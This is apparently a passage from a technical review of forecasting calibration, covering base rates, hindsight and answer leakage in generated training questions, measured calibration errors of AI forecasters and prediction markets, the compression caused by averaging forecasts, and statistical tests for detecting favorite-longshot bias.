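The share of questions that resolve yes varies widely, even among samples from the same platform. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports rates for 200 market questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports them for KalshiBench, a set of 1,531 Kalshi questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give a historical figure for Metaculus in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

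| Questions | Resolved yes |
|---|---|
| Polymarket, in ForecastBench | 11% |
| Metaculus, in ForecastBench | 15% |
| Manifold, in ForecastBench | 18% |
| Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, early 2025 | 18.8% |
| Metaculus, historical rate | about 30% |
| Kalshi, in Le's data | 38.1% |
| Kalshi, in KalshiBench | 42.3% |

The share of questions that resolve yes depends partly on their subject and format. In a sample of 300 KalshiBench questions, 60% of those about companies resolved yes, compared with 21% of those about elections. If an election has 20 candidates and a separate question for each, only 5% of the questions can resolve yes.

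A different yes-rate is not an error in itself, because a model that can recognize the kind of question can learn a separate rate for each. Problems arise when the model applies the rate from one source to similar-looking questions from another.

Suppose a model is well calibrated on questions with a yes-rate of 38.1%, and a user gives it questions with a rate of 18.8%. If the evidence for yes and no answers looks the same in both sets, the correct odds are 0.376 times the model's odds:

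| Model's forecast | Correct forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 70% | 47% |

This error is in the intercept of the recalibration equation, not the slope, but a developer who looked only at forecasts below 10% could mistake it for a favorite-longshot bias.

Always predicting the share of questions that resolve yes can earn much of a model's score. On the Metaculus questions in the Thinking Machines article, answering 18.8% every time earns 22.3 points, about half of the trained model's 45.8. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning this rate, and that part would not carry over to a source with a different rate.

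### Questions written from the news

Developers who need more questions than the platforms offer use language models to write them from news articles. If the article appeared after the event, the choice of question depends on the outcome. Paleka and colleagues point out that journalists report far more often on events that happen than on unsurprising events that don't.

Suppose 1,000 possible mergers each have a 10% chance of happening. Journalists cover 80 of the 100 that happen and 45 of the 900 that do not. Questions based on those articles resolve yes 64% of the time. The ratio s₁ / s₀ is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so selection multiplies the odds of a yes by 16.

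Questions written afterward can also be too specific. One generated dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this without knowing the answer, and Paleka and colleagues estimate that such questions make up over 90% of that dataset. Even weak classifiers answered its yes/no questions with more than 80% accuracy. Adding altered versions that resolve the other way balances the answers, but many questions remain implausibly specific.

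A developer can avoid hindsight by writing questions before the outcomes are known. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions by early October 2025, all with deadlines by the end of that year, and determined the answers in January 2026. Of the questions, 29.1% resolved yes. Those about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no.

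Turtel and colleagues get a similar separation in *Future-as-Label* by writing each question from news published before its cutoff date. But they discard questions that a second model can't answer with high confidence from later news. Whether a question is discarded can depend on its outcome, because one article can prove that an obscure event happened, but it is harder to prove that it didn't.

OpenForecaster's training questions come from articles that already contain the answers. Chandak and colleagues had one model write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 articles. A second model removed questions that were ambiguous, not about the future or not supported by the article, and kept the best one per article. It then rewrote passages that revealed the answer. More than 40% of the selected questions had contained the answer word for word. Rewriting and rejection eliminated about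 90% of these cases, and a text search removed the rest. Further filters for answer type and date left about 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions.

Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting, probably because it had learned to look for leaked answers in the questions, while training on 10,000 fully filtered questions made it better. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version of the paper, gives this result more prominence and presents careful filtering as what makes generated questions useful.

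As a second safeguard, OpenForecaster only adds news articles to a prompt if they are at least a month older than the question's resolution date. This fails if the news reported the event more than a month late. For the test questions, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which the answer was known. They didn't do this for the training questions because of the cost.

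Questions written from reported answers can also leave out the chance that the event doesn't happen, and neither safeguard fixes this. OpenForecaster's example question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The question exists because parliament confirmed someone. A model trained on such questions learns how likely each candidate is if the vote takes place. When someone asks this kind of question in advance, the vote might still be postponed, so the model's probability for the leading candidate would be too high.

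Answers can also leak through the model's original training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats any question that resolved before that data ends as a possible leak, because the model may have memorized the answer. If this happens during outcome training, the reward favors probabilities near 0% or 100%, which will be too extreme for questions whose answers the model hasn't memorized.

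A model's knowledge cutoff is often uncertain. The Qwen3 models behind OpenForecaster have no official cutoff, and their most common answers when prompted for one were October 2023 and June 2024. The training questions resolve between January 2024 and April 2025, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of the answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

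### Linked questions

One election can lead to a question for each candidate, one for each region, and many more about policies that depend on the winner. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count an average of 2.4 contracts per event group on Polymarket, with 144 in the largest group.

Repetition of this kind doesn't bias the best forecast as long as the number of questions is unrelated to the outcome. Over many elections, each type of question still resolves yes as often as it should. But the training set contains less independent information than its size suggests. A common approximation for the effective number of questions is

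n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of questions, k is the number per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. For 100 questions in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 18. The standard error of an observed frequency near 50% is then 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for independent questions.

Linked questions also affect which topics the model learns to forecast well. If every question counts equally in training, the model will probably improve most on events with many linked questions, such as elections, even if its users rarely ask about them.

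To limit repetition, *FutureWorld* sorts about 2,000 candidate questions a day into clusters of similar ones and keeps one from each, leaving 500. It chooses them before the events happen, so the choice can't depend on the outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* limits how many times it uses the same event. The number of forecast dates grows with the square root of the event's length, so a market with 100 eligible days gets ten dates and one with 25 gets five.

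Giving every event group equal weight can introduce a bias of its own if the number of questions in a group depends on what happened. Suppose an exchange asks each month whether a certain minister will resign that month, and stops once the minister has resigned. If the chance is always 10%, then 10% of all such questions resolve yes. But the yes-rate is 100% for a minister who resigns in the first month and 10% for one who resigns in the tenth. The average yes-rate is about 26% when each minister counts equally.

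The answer to one question can also reveal the answer to a related one. Training a model on who won an election, for example, gives it information about who won the primaries. Training in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues object that the model is then trained only on short-range forecasts, because it has always just been trained on the preceding events. Chandak and colleagues compared date order with random order and saw no notable difference.

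### Missing disasters and missing answers

Some events are so rare that the training data contain no examples of them. Finance researchers call this the peso problem. Mexico kept the peso fixed to the dollar in the early 1970s, yet Mexican interest rates stayed above American ones, as if investors expected the peso to lose value. For years this looked like a mistake, until Mexico devalued the peso in 1976.

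Mantic's training questions cover August 2024 to December 2025. A disaster with a 2% chance per year has about a 97% chance of not happening in a period that long. If it didn't happen, training would lower the model's forecasts of the disaster and its consequences, such as a stock market crash or a halt in air travel. More questions about the same months would not help, because their outcomes would also come from a period without the disaster.

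The resulting forecasts for rare disasters are too low, which is the opposite of the favorite-longshot bias. The same gap in the record can make a market look more biased than it is, because contracts that pay only in a disaster lose every time during a period without one, even if their prices are right. This could be a problem for prediction markets with a few years of data, but not for horse racing, where longshots win regularly in a sample of millions.

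Disasters can also prevent questions from being resolved or asked. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their answers, one question had no valid answer because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. Its third-quarter revenue is zero, but few journalists will still be writing about it, so a system that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce one about that revenue.

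The expert also found two questions with the wrong yes/no answer, one in each direction. Such errors pull the learned probabilities toward the middle. If 2% of all yes answers and 2% of all no answers are wrong, a 1% event appears to happen 3% of the time and a 99% event 97% of the time. A perfect learner would reproduce those figures, which would look like a favorite-longshot bias. In practice, more of the errors may be incorrect no answers, because an automated search can miss an obscure event that did happen.

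Many questions never get an answer. About 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. *FutureWorld* discarded an average of 36% of its questions over five days because the answer was not available on the evening it checked. If yes and no answers are equally likely to be late, these discards only shrink the dataset. Otherwise, they also skew the yes-rate. For example, if 30 of 100 questions would resolve yes, and the check misses 6 of those and 30 of the other 70, the yes-rate among the remaining questions rises from 30% to 37.5%.

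In *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of play-money prediction markets, 98,456 of 140,090 yes/no markets had resolved yes or no. To test its main result, the study assumes first that all the other markets resolved no, then that they all resolved yes. If 30% of the resolved markets were yes, the yes-rate for all markets could be anywhere between these two extremes, from 21% to 51%. Waiting longer for answers narrows this range, and *FutureWorld* waits an extra day in the benchmark it uses to compare models.

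## Calibration errors measured in current AI forecasters

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as prediction markets on some sets of questions and less accurate on others. Some researchers find AI forecasts too close to 50%, and others find them too extreme. Most of the evidence concerns general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude, not forecasters trained on resolved outcomes.

### Accuracy against market prices

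The largest comparison uses ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and software generates the other half from data series such as stock prices. For the platform questions, forecasters normally see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts on platform questions that had resolved by August 2026. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen. None scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

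The benchmark's organizers also ran their own baseline models with and without the market price. Without the price, the typical Brier score was about 0.235, little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The typical score improved to about 0.10 when the models saw the price, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the models' adjustments usually made the forecast less accurate.

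The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

Metaculus ran a tournament in early 2026 with 173 AI bots and 297 questions. It compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 of the questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bot team trailed by 1.25 points, with an interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so combining forecasts accounted for much of the bot team's strength.

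None of these three analyses reports whether the AI forecasts were compressed or too extreme. Smaller studies say more about that, and they also compare AI forecasts with market prices:

- Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast every match of the tournament. The models could search the web, including for odds.
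- Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. It usually has ten agents based on OpenAI's o3 research a question separately, and then combines their forecasts.
- *LLM-as-a-Prophet* covers Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gave 23 models the same news and Kalshi prices for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports.

| Study | Forecaster | Sample | Market price | AI Brier score | Market Brier score |
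|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (scale of 0 to 2) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 104 matches | Available by search | 0.471 | 0.469 |
| Alur and colleagues, live markets | AIA Forecaster | 64 questions | Hidden | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | AIA Forecaster | 76 questions | Shown | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | GPT-5 | 1,367 events | Shown | 0.184 | 0.187 |

Claude had the best Brier score of the four World Cup models. The gaps in the World Cup, live-market and Prophet Arena rows are too small to show that either side was better.

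The AIA Forecaster did worse on a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about 322 heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology. It scored 0.126, against 0.111 for the market. A weighted average of about two-thirds market price and one-third AI forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone. The AI forecasts therefore contained some information that the prices lacked.

### Compressed or too extreme?

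The most recent evidence is against strong compression of forecasts toward 50%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 with web search on 243 platform questions and 1,344 data-series questions from ForecastBench. They multiplied the logit of each forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which is the right correction if the recalibration slope is 1.73 and the intercept is zero. This made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

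Mild compression could still be present. Suppose the true slope is 1.2, so that events forecast at 70% happen 73% of the time. Multiplying the logit by √3 would raise the forecast from 70% to 81%, so it would go from three points too low to eight points too high.

A year earlier, the same correction had improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on 498 ForecastBench questions, with a best multiplier of 2.27. Alur and colleagues conclude that language models hedge toward 50%, probably because of training on human feedback. But they applied the correction to combined forecasts, and combining forecasts can itself pull them toward 50%. The superforecasters' median forecast also needed stretching, with a best multiplier of 1.72.

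In the World Cup study, all four models were underconfident about the result they gave the highest probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.068 and 0.116. Betting odds also underestimated moderate favorites. Those priced near 48% won 62% of their matches, and those priced near 62% won 78%, while heavy favorites won about as often as their odds implied. The models' probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's.

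The models may therefore have repeated a bias in the odds, or favorites may have been lucky. One tournament has too few matches to tell which. If a third of the matches fell into each price group, the standard error of a win rate near 48% would be about eight percentage points.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) finds overconfidence in the probabilities that models state, which suggests their forecasts are too extreme. The paper's small calibration model, which learns from both outcomes and human forecasts, improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125.

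The other study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 KalshiBench questions without giving them prices or news. It reports overconfidence in all five, but four of the calibration results are unreliable. The prompt asked each model for a yes/no answer and then for the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times, yet gave a probability below 50% only once. It probably gave its confidence in its answer rather than the probability of yes, so the scoring treated a confident no as a confident yes. Three other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

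GPT-5.2 was still overconfident if its figures are read as confidence in its answers. When it stated more than 90%, its answer was wrong about 28% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 used the scale as intended, so its results can be read directly. Five of its ten forecast bins were:

| Average forecast | Resolved yes | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 36 |
| 25% | 33% | 42 |
| 57% | 35% | 34 |
| 75% | 54% | 24 |
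| 95% | 70% | 20 |

Fitting the recalibration equation to all ten bins gives a slope of about 0.48, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. Claude's forecasts were therefore much too extreme. Events it gave a 5% chance happened about four times that often, which is the opposite of the favorite-longshot bias. Lack of news may be part of the reason, because the questions were about events months after the model's knowledge cutoff.

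*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that most models were more conservative than the market, but it compares them only on contracts that resolved yes. Lower forecasts on those contracts could mean that the models compress forecasts toward 50% or that they give lower forecasts for every contract. The same comparison on contracts that resolved no would distinguish the two. On Kalshi, where Yes contracts tend to be overpriced, lower forecasts would partly correct the market's error. GPT-5's expected calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market, but this measure doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

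Claude's answers without news were too extreme, while the AIA Forecaster's combined answers after extensive research were too close to 50%, so these results don't support a single correction for all AI forecasters. The studies also used different models and questions, so they can't show which of these differences caused the opposite errors.

### Outcome-trained forecasters

Published results for outcome-trained forecasters usually give the size of the calibration error without its direction. In the experiments described earlier, the better-calibrated models had an ECE between about 0.04 and 0.10 after training. Those figures come from different question sets, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's 0.120 on KalshiBench.

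Turtel and colleagues found that training with four of their five scoring rules improved the Brier score over the untrained model on 965 test questions, at the 1% significance level. This is good evidence that outcome training helps.

Public leaderboards can't isolate the effect of outcome training. ForecastBench, for example, lets entrants combine search, fine-tuning and several models. In July 2026, the top three entries on its preliminary leaderboard came from Torchcast, a developer that combines its own trained models with commercial ones.

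Outcome training may not be the best way to fix calibration either. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, the separate calibration model from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* outperformed fine-tuning for forecasting. A separate calibrator can correct the probabilities without changing how the forecaster reasons.

### Evidence of a favorite-longshot bias

No published study appears to have tested AI forecasters for a favorite-longshot bias by sorting their errors by market price or by subject, so the available evidence is indirect.

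AI forecasters can acquire the bias by copying prices. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree. But if a model does copy prices, comparing its score with the market's won't reveal a bias that both share.

A model's calibration may depend on how the prompt presents the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied bets on which words company executives would use in calls with investors. Models were better calibrated when the prompt told them to treat the market probability as a baseline to evaluate.

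Dominus also grouped forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. Compared with the market, the average forecaster did worst when the price was close to 0% or 100%, with a gap of 0.035 in Brier score between the groups nearest to and farthest from 50%. Forecasts compressed toward 50% would produce this pattern, but so would random errors, because a forecaster can improve only slightly on an accurate price of 2% but can do much worse. About half of the platform questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so the data to test these explanations directly already exist.

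*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) comes closer to showing that models overstate the chance of unlikely events. It tested the ranges that models gave for future values in subjects such as epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. More capable models detected growth better, but they also raised the top of their ranges further. This helped when growth continued and hurt when it did not, which was more common. A model with this tendency would probably overstate the chance that infections or prices pass a very high level. But the finding concerns one kind of longshot, and the same model might understate the chance of a sudden collapse.

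Models can also misjudge an event's probability depending on whether the outcome is good or bad. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. Fourteen leaned toward optimism, and the other two, both from Anthropic, leaned toward pessimism. Optimism would look like a favorite-longshot bias in a test where most longshots are hopeful events, such as peace agreements, and like the reverse bias if most are disasters.

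Comparisons of AI forecasters by subject use scores that don't show the direction of calibration errors. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasting performance across event categories. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.172 for elections and 0.357 for questions about what people would say, but neither score shows whether its forecasts were compressed toward 50%, as Kalshi's political prices are.

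This evidence doesn't establish a general favorite-longshot bias in AI forecasters. The most direct evidence about longshots, Claude's KalshiBench results, suggests the opposite bias, but it covers only one model working without news.

### Why averaging compresses forecasts

Many AI forecasting systems average several forecasts, which can compress the result toward 50% even when every forecast is well calibrated. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that raises their estimate to 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four. Together they make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%.

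Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If two calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, no weighted average of their forecasts that gives weight to both can be calibrated. Let p₁ and p₂ be the forecasts, y the outcome and q = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂ their average, and let E denote the mean over many questions. Because p₁ is calibrated, events given a forecast of p₁ happen a fraction p₁ of the time, so E[p₁ · y] = E[p₁²]. The same holds for p₂. It follows that

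E[q · y] = w · E[p₁²] + (1 − w) · E[p₂²] = E[q²] + w · (1 − w) · E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

If q were calibrated, E[q · y] would equal E[q²]. The last term is positive whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree, so q can't be calibrated. The term also gives the direction of the error. In a regression of outcomes on q, the slope is

1 + w · (1 − w) · E[(p₁ − p₂)²] / Var(q)

which is always above 1. If both forecasters in the example always say either 80% or 20%, the slope is 1.47. On the logit scale used for the recalibration slope, it is 2. A betting pool has the same problem when bettors can't see one another's final bets.

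Shared evidence weakens the effect. The table shows the correct probability when both forecasters say 80%, depending on how much of their evidence is the same:

| Evidence | Combined odds | Correct probability | Multiplier needed for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 4 | 80% | 1 |
| Half shared | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 89% | 1.5 |
| None shared | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% | 2 |

In the middle row, the forecasters share one piece of evidence that doubles the odds, and each has a private piece that doubles them again. Adding the logits of their two forecasts would count the shared piece twice.

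Forecasters may also disagree because of noise, and the theorem doesn't apply in that case. If a model reads the same articles three times and answers 60%, 70% and 80%, all three answers are based on the same evidence. This noise makes individual forecasts too extreme, and averaging corrects that.

Forecasts from repeated runs of one model contain a lot of random noise. Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score of their GPT-5.1 forecaster by 6.6% by averaging ten runs, which implies that forecasts for the same question have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points across runs. Averaging also removed 76% of the squared error that arose when the probabilities of an event and its opposite didn't add up to 100%, which suggests that most of that inconsistency was noise.

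Different models can contribute more independent information than repeated runs of one model, but they often don't. The four World Cup models had the same favorite in 92% of matches. In the article published by Thinking Machines, Mantic found that most leading models made similar predictions, while Grok 4 and its own outcome-trained model differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The combined forecast from such a mix is more likely to need stretching toward 0% or 100% than one from five runs of a single model.

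### Pushing averages away from 50%

A common correction averages the logits of n forecasts and multiplies the result by a number d:

logit(combined forecast) = (d / n) · Σ logit(pᵢ)

If the prior is even odds, d = 1 is right when all n forecasters share the same evidence, and d = n is right when their evidence is independent. The AIA Forecaster multiplies the log odds of its single combined forecast by d = √3, a value Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed in 2022, which turns an 80% forecast into 92%. Alur and colleagues chose a fixed value to avoid fitting the correction to their test questions. When they instead estimated the correction from an older set of questions, the Brier score improved only from 0.114 to 0.110.

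The correction works poorly for kinds of events that usually don't happen. It stretches forecasts away from 50%, but averaging pulls them toward the event's usual frequency. Suppose such events happen 10% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 20%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the correct probability is 36%. Multiplying the logit by √3 would instead lower the forecast to 8%, because 20% is below 50%. A better correction would stretch forecasts away from 10%.

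It can also overcorrect longshots. If a system forecasts 5% for an event with a 3% chance, the correction lowers the forecast to 0.6%. The added Brier loss rises only from 0.0004 to 0.0006, but the added log loss grows about fivefold. A developer who chooses d by its effect on the Brier score could therefore turn a mild favorite-longshot bias into a larger error in the opposite direction without noticing.

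## Tests that would reveal a distortion

A developer can catch that kind of mistake only with a test that shows whether forecasts are too high or too low and that examines probabilities near 0% and near 100% separately. The same test works for market prices and for any AI forecaster.

### Fixing the forecasts and the analysis in advance

The first step is to store every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, because a forecast made later can draw on leaked answers. The record should include the model version, the prompt, the number of runs averaged and the market price when the forecast was made. An analyst can then sort the model's errors by market price as well as by the model's own probability. This shows whether a model that follows the market has also picked up the market's bias.

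The analyst should also choose the probability ranges, time horizons and weights before seeing any results. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buying longshots on Polymarket lost money when they weighted every contract equally but made money when they weighted every event group equally. Someone who picks the weighting afterward can report either result. Qiu and Qiu avoided part of this problem in their study of weather markets. They wrote the 10-cent limit for longshots into their research plan, and fixed the price ranges and time windows for their betting test before looking at the final month of data.

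### Two regressions

The recalibration equation from the first section, with intercept a and slope b, needs only pairs of forecasts and outcomes.

Bürgi and colleagues estimated Kalshi's price coefficients with a simpler regression, which the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969:

Y − P = α + ψP

P is the forecast or price, and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The left side is the forecast error, which is positive when the forecast was too low. ψ is the change in the average error per unit increase in the forecast, and α is the error the line implies at a forecast of zero. The line crosses zero at P = −α / ψ. If forecasts are unbiased at every level, both coefficients are zero, which an F-test can check jointly.

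The common errors leave different traces in the two regressions, provided that the forecasts are spread fairly evenly around 50%:

| Error | a | b | α | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed toward 50% | near 0 | above 1 | negative | positive |
| Too extreme | near 0 | below 1 | positive | negative |
| Too high in general | negative | near 1 | negative | near 0 |

The F-test's p-value alone can't distinguish these cases. On Kalshi, the test rejects the hypothesis that prices are unbiased both for events with a single contract and for events where only one of several contracts can win. For single contracts, the fitted line, in cents, is −0.6 + 0.045P. It crosses zero at 13 cents, so the main error is that likely outcomes are priced too low. For mutually exclusive contracts, the line is −1.76 + 0.017P, which is below zero at every possible price, so Yes is overpriced.

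Bürgi and colleagues include only the Yes side of each trade. The No side has the price 1 − P and the opposite error, so adding it would double the apparent sample without adding information. Including both sides would also hide a general tendency to overprice Yes. The average price would be exactly 50 cents and the average error zero, so the fitted line would have to cross zero at 50 cents whatever the real pattern. Both problems also arise when a forecaster answers both a question and its opposite.

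The linear regression is easy to read in percentage points, but it fits a straight line to errors that usually curve. The logit version follows the curve better and gives more weight to forecasts near 0% and 100%. Neither is a good test of the very lowest forecasts, because both coefficients depend on the whole range of forecasts. A better test for those is to count how many events with forecasts of, say, 2% to 4% happened.

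### Clustering by event group

Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if every outcome were independent. Bürgi and colleagues describe two ways Kalshi prices violate this. If one contract in a mutually exclusive group wins, the others must lose, so the contracts' errors are negatively correlated. If they record a contract's price on ten days, all ten errors depend on the same outcome, so they are positively correlated. Bürgi and colleagues therefore use standard errors that allow for correlation within each event group and within each contract.

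Another way to do this is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws event groups at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many groups as the original, keeping each group's questions together. The analyst then refits the regression on thousands of such samples to see how much the coefficients vary.

Clustering can change a conclusion. Le measured how much larger the recalibration slope is for large political trades than for single-contract trades:

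| Exchange | Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Each trade independent | 0.53 | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| Kalshi | Clustered by event group | 0.63 | 0.12 to 1.80 |
| Polymarket | Each trade independent | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.54 |
| Polymarket | Clustered by contract | 0.21 | −0.31 to 1.12 |

The Kalshi result holds, but with a much wider interval, because the millions of political trades concern only 850 event groups. The Polymarket result is not significant once the analysis accounts for multiple trades on the same contract.

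A bootstrap that compares two forecasters should use the difference between their scores on each question. Yuan and colleagues explain that most of the variation in Brier scores comes from some questions being harder than others. Taking differences removes this variation, so a small but steady advantage becomes visible even if the forecasters' separate intervals overlap almost completely.

### What overall scores hide

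An error at one end of the probability scale barely affects an overall score, so a forecaster with such an error can look perfectly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster forecasts 3% for a tenth of its questions when the true chance is 1%, and is perfect on the rest. It overstates those chances by a factor of three, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.002, and its Brier score is only 0.00004 worse than if it had forecast 1%.

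Opposite errors in two subjects can also cancel within a bin. Le estimates that political contracts priced at 75 cents on Kalshi win 88.6% of the time and weather contracts at the same price win 69.1%. If 30% of the 75-cent contracts are political and 70% are about the weather, the combined win rate is 75%. A reliability curve for the whole set would then lie on the diagonal at 75 cents, even though both kinds of contract are mispriced.

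Qiu and Qiu give a real example of an error that does not show up in overall scores. In their temperature markets, prices between 75 and 95 cents became much too high in the last 12 hours before the day's peak. Over the same hours, the Brier score, the log score and a third score that accounts for the order of the temperatures all improved quickly. Most prices were becoming more accurate, and the contracts with the large error were too few to change the average.

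Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will also have an ECE above zero. The observed frequency in each bin differs from the forecast by chance, and ECE adds up the absolute differences, so they can't cancel out. For 300 independent questions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.06. For 965 questions, the size of the test set in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, it would be about 0.03. The best model in that comparison had an ECE of 0.043, so much of its measured error could be due to chance.

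Even a perfect forecaster can have a measured calibration error above zero. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated cases whose probabilities are known exactly. It tests a stricter measure than expected calibration error (ECE), the largest calibration error in any subgroup. The estimated error was above zero at every sample size, even when the forecasts were the true probabilities. An analyst should therefore compare a measured ECE with the value a perfect forecaster would get on the same questions. Simulating outcomes from the stated forecasts a few thousand times gives that value.

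### How many events a test needs

Suppose a forecaster states q for a group of independent events whose true chance is p. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of events needed for an 80% chance of detecting the error is approximately

n = ((1.96 · √(q(1 − q)) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (q − p))²

| Stated | True chance | Independent events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 440 |
| 5% | 3% | 810 |
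| 52% | 50% | 4,900 |
| 70% | 82.5% | 95 |

In the first row, a true chance of 3% would produce about 13 yes outcomes among 440 events, and a true chance of 1% would produce between four and five. The test rejects the 3% forecast if six or fewer outcomes are yes, which happens about 2% of the time when the forecast is right and 84% of the time when the true chance is 1%.

These numbers count only events in one narrow range, so the whole test must be larger. If one forecast in ten is near 3%, a developer needs about 4,400 questions. A test set of 965 would contain about 97 such forecasts, and about three of those events would be expected to happen if the true chance were 3%, compared with one if it were 1%. The published tests of outcome-trained forecasters are too small to settle whether those models overstate chances this low.

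Linked questions further increase the number of questions needed. Forecasting the same 440 events on ten different days gives 4,400 forecasts but only 440 outcomes. If questions come in groups of ten, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.05, the number needed rises by 45%, to about 640. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 2,400.

A regression over the whole range of forecasts can detect general compression with fewer questions than separate tests of each bin, because it uses every forecast. Detecting a slope of 1.2 takes roughly 900 independent questions spread evenly between 5% and 95%. But the regression assumes that the error has the same form everywhere, so a forecaster could have a slope of 1 overall and still overstate the rarest events.

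### False patterns in subgroups

Betting prices are compressed in some subjects and too extreme in others, so an analyst has good reason to divide the forecasts into groups. But each division leaves fewer questions per group. With 100 independent questions spread evenly over the scale, the standard error of the recalibration slope is about 0.21. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answered 100 questions in each of 54 combinations of six subjects and nine horizons, its estimated slopes would run from about 0.5 to 1.5, and two or three would differ significantly from 1 by chance. An analyst could easily invent an explanation for each, such as overreaction to weather forecasts or underreaction to political news.

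Randomly arranged slopes can appear to have a structure. Le's descriptive model uses subject, horizon and trade size to explain the slopes of 216 groups of Kalshi trades. When Le shuffled the slopes among the groups and refitted the model, it still explained 33% of their variation on average, and 53% in the most extreme of 5,000 shuffles. It explained 87% with the slopes in their real arrangement, so the pattern isn't only chance, but 40% or 50% would have been little evidence of a pattern.

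A few contracts can also determine a subgroup's slope. Electoral College contracts make up only 7.4% of the political trades made one to three hours before closing, but leaving them out lowers Le's slope for that period from 0.93 to 0.69. Repeating the estimate without each large component in turn is a quick way to find such dependence.

The usual remedy is to shrink noisy estimates toward the average. If true slopes vary among subgroups with a standard deviation of τ, and a subgroup's estimate has a standard error of s, the shrunken estimate is

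average + τ² / (τ² + s²) · (estimate − average)

If the average slope is 1, the estimated slope is 1.4 and τ is 0.1, then with 100 questions s is 0.21 and the shrunken slope is 1.07. With 1,000 questions, s is 0.067 and the shrunken slope is 1.28. The same estimate therefore justifies almost no correction with 100 questions but a substantial one with 1,000.

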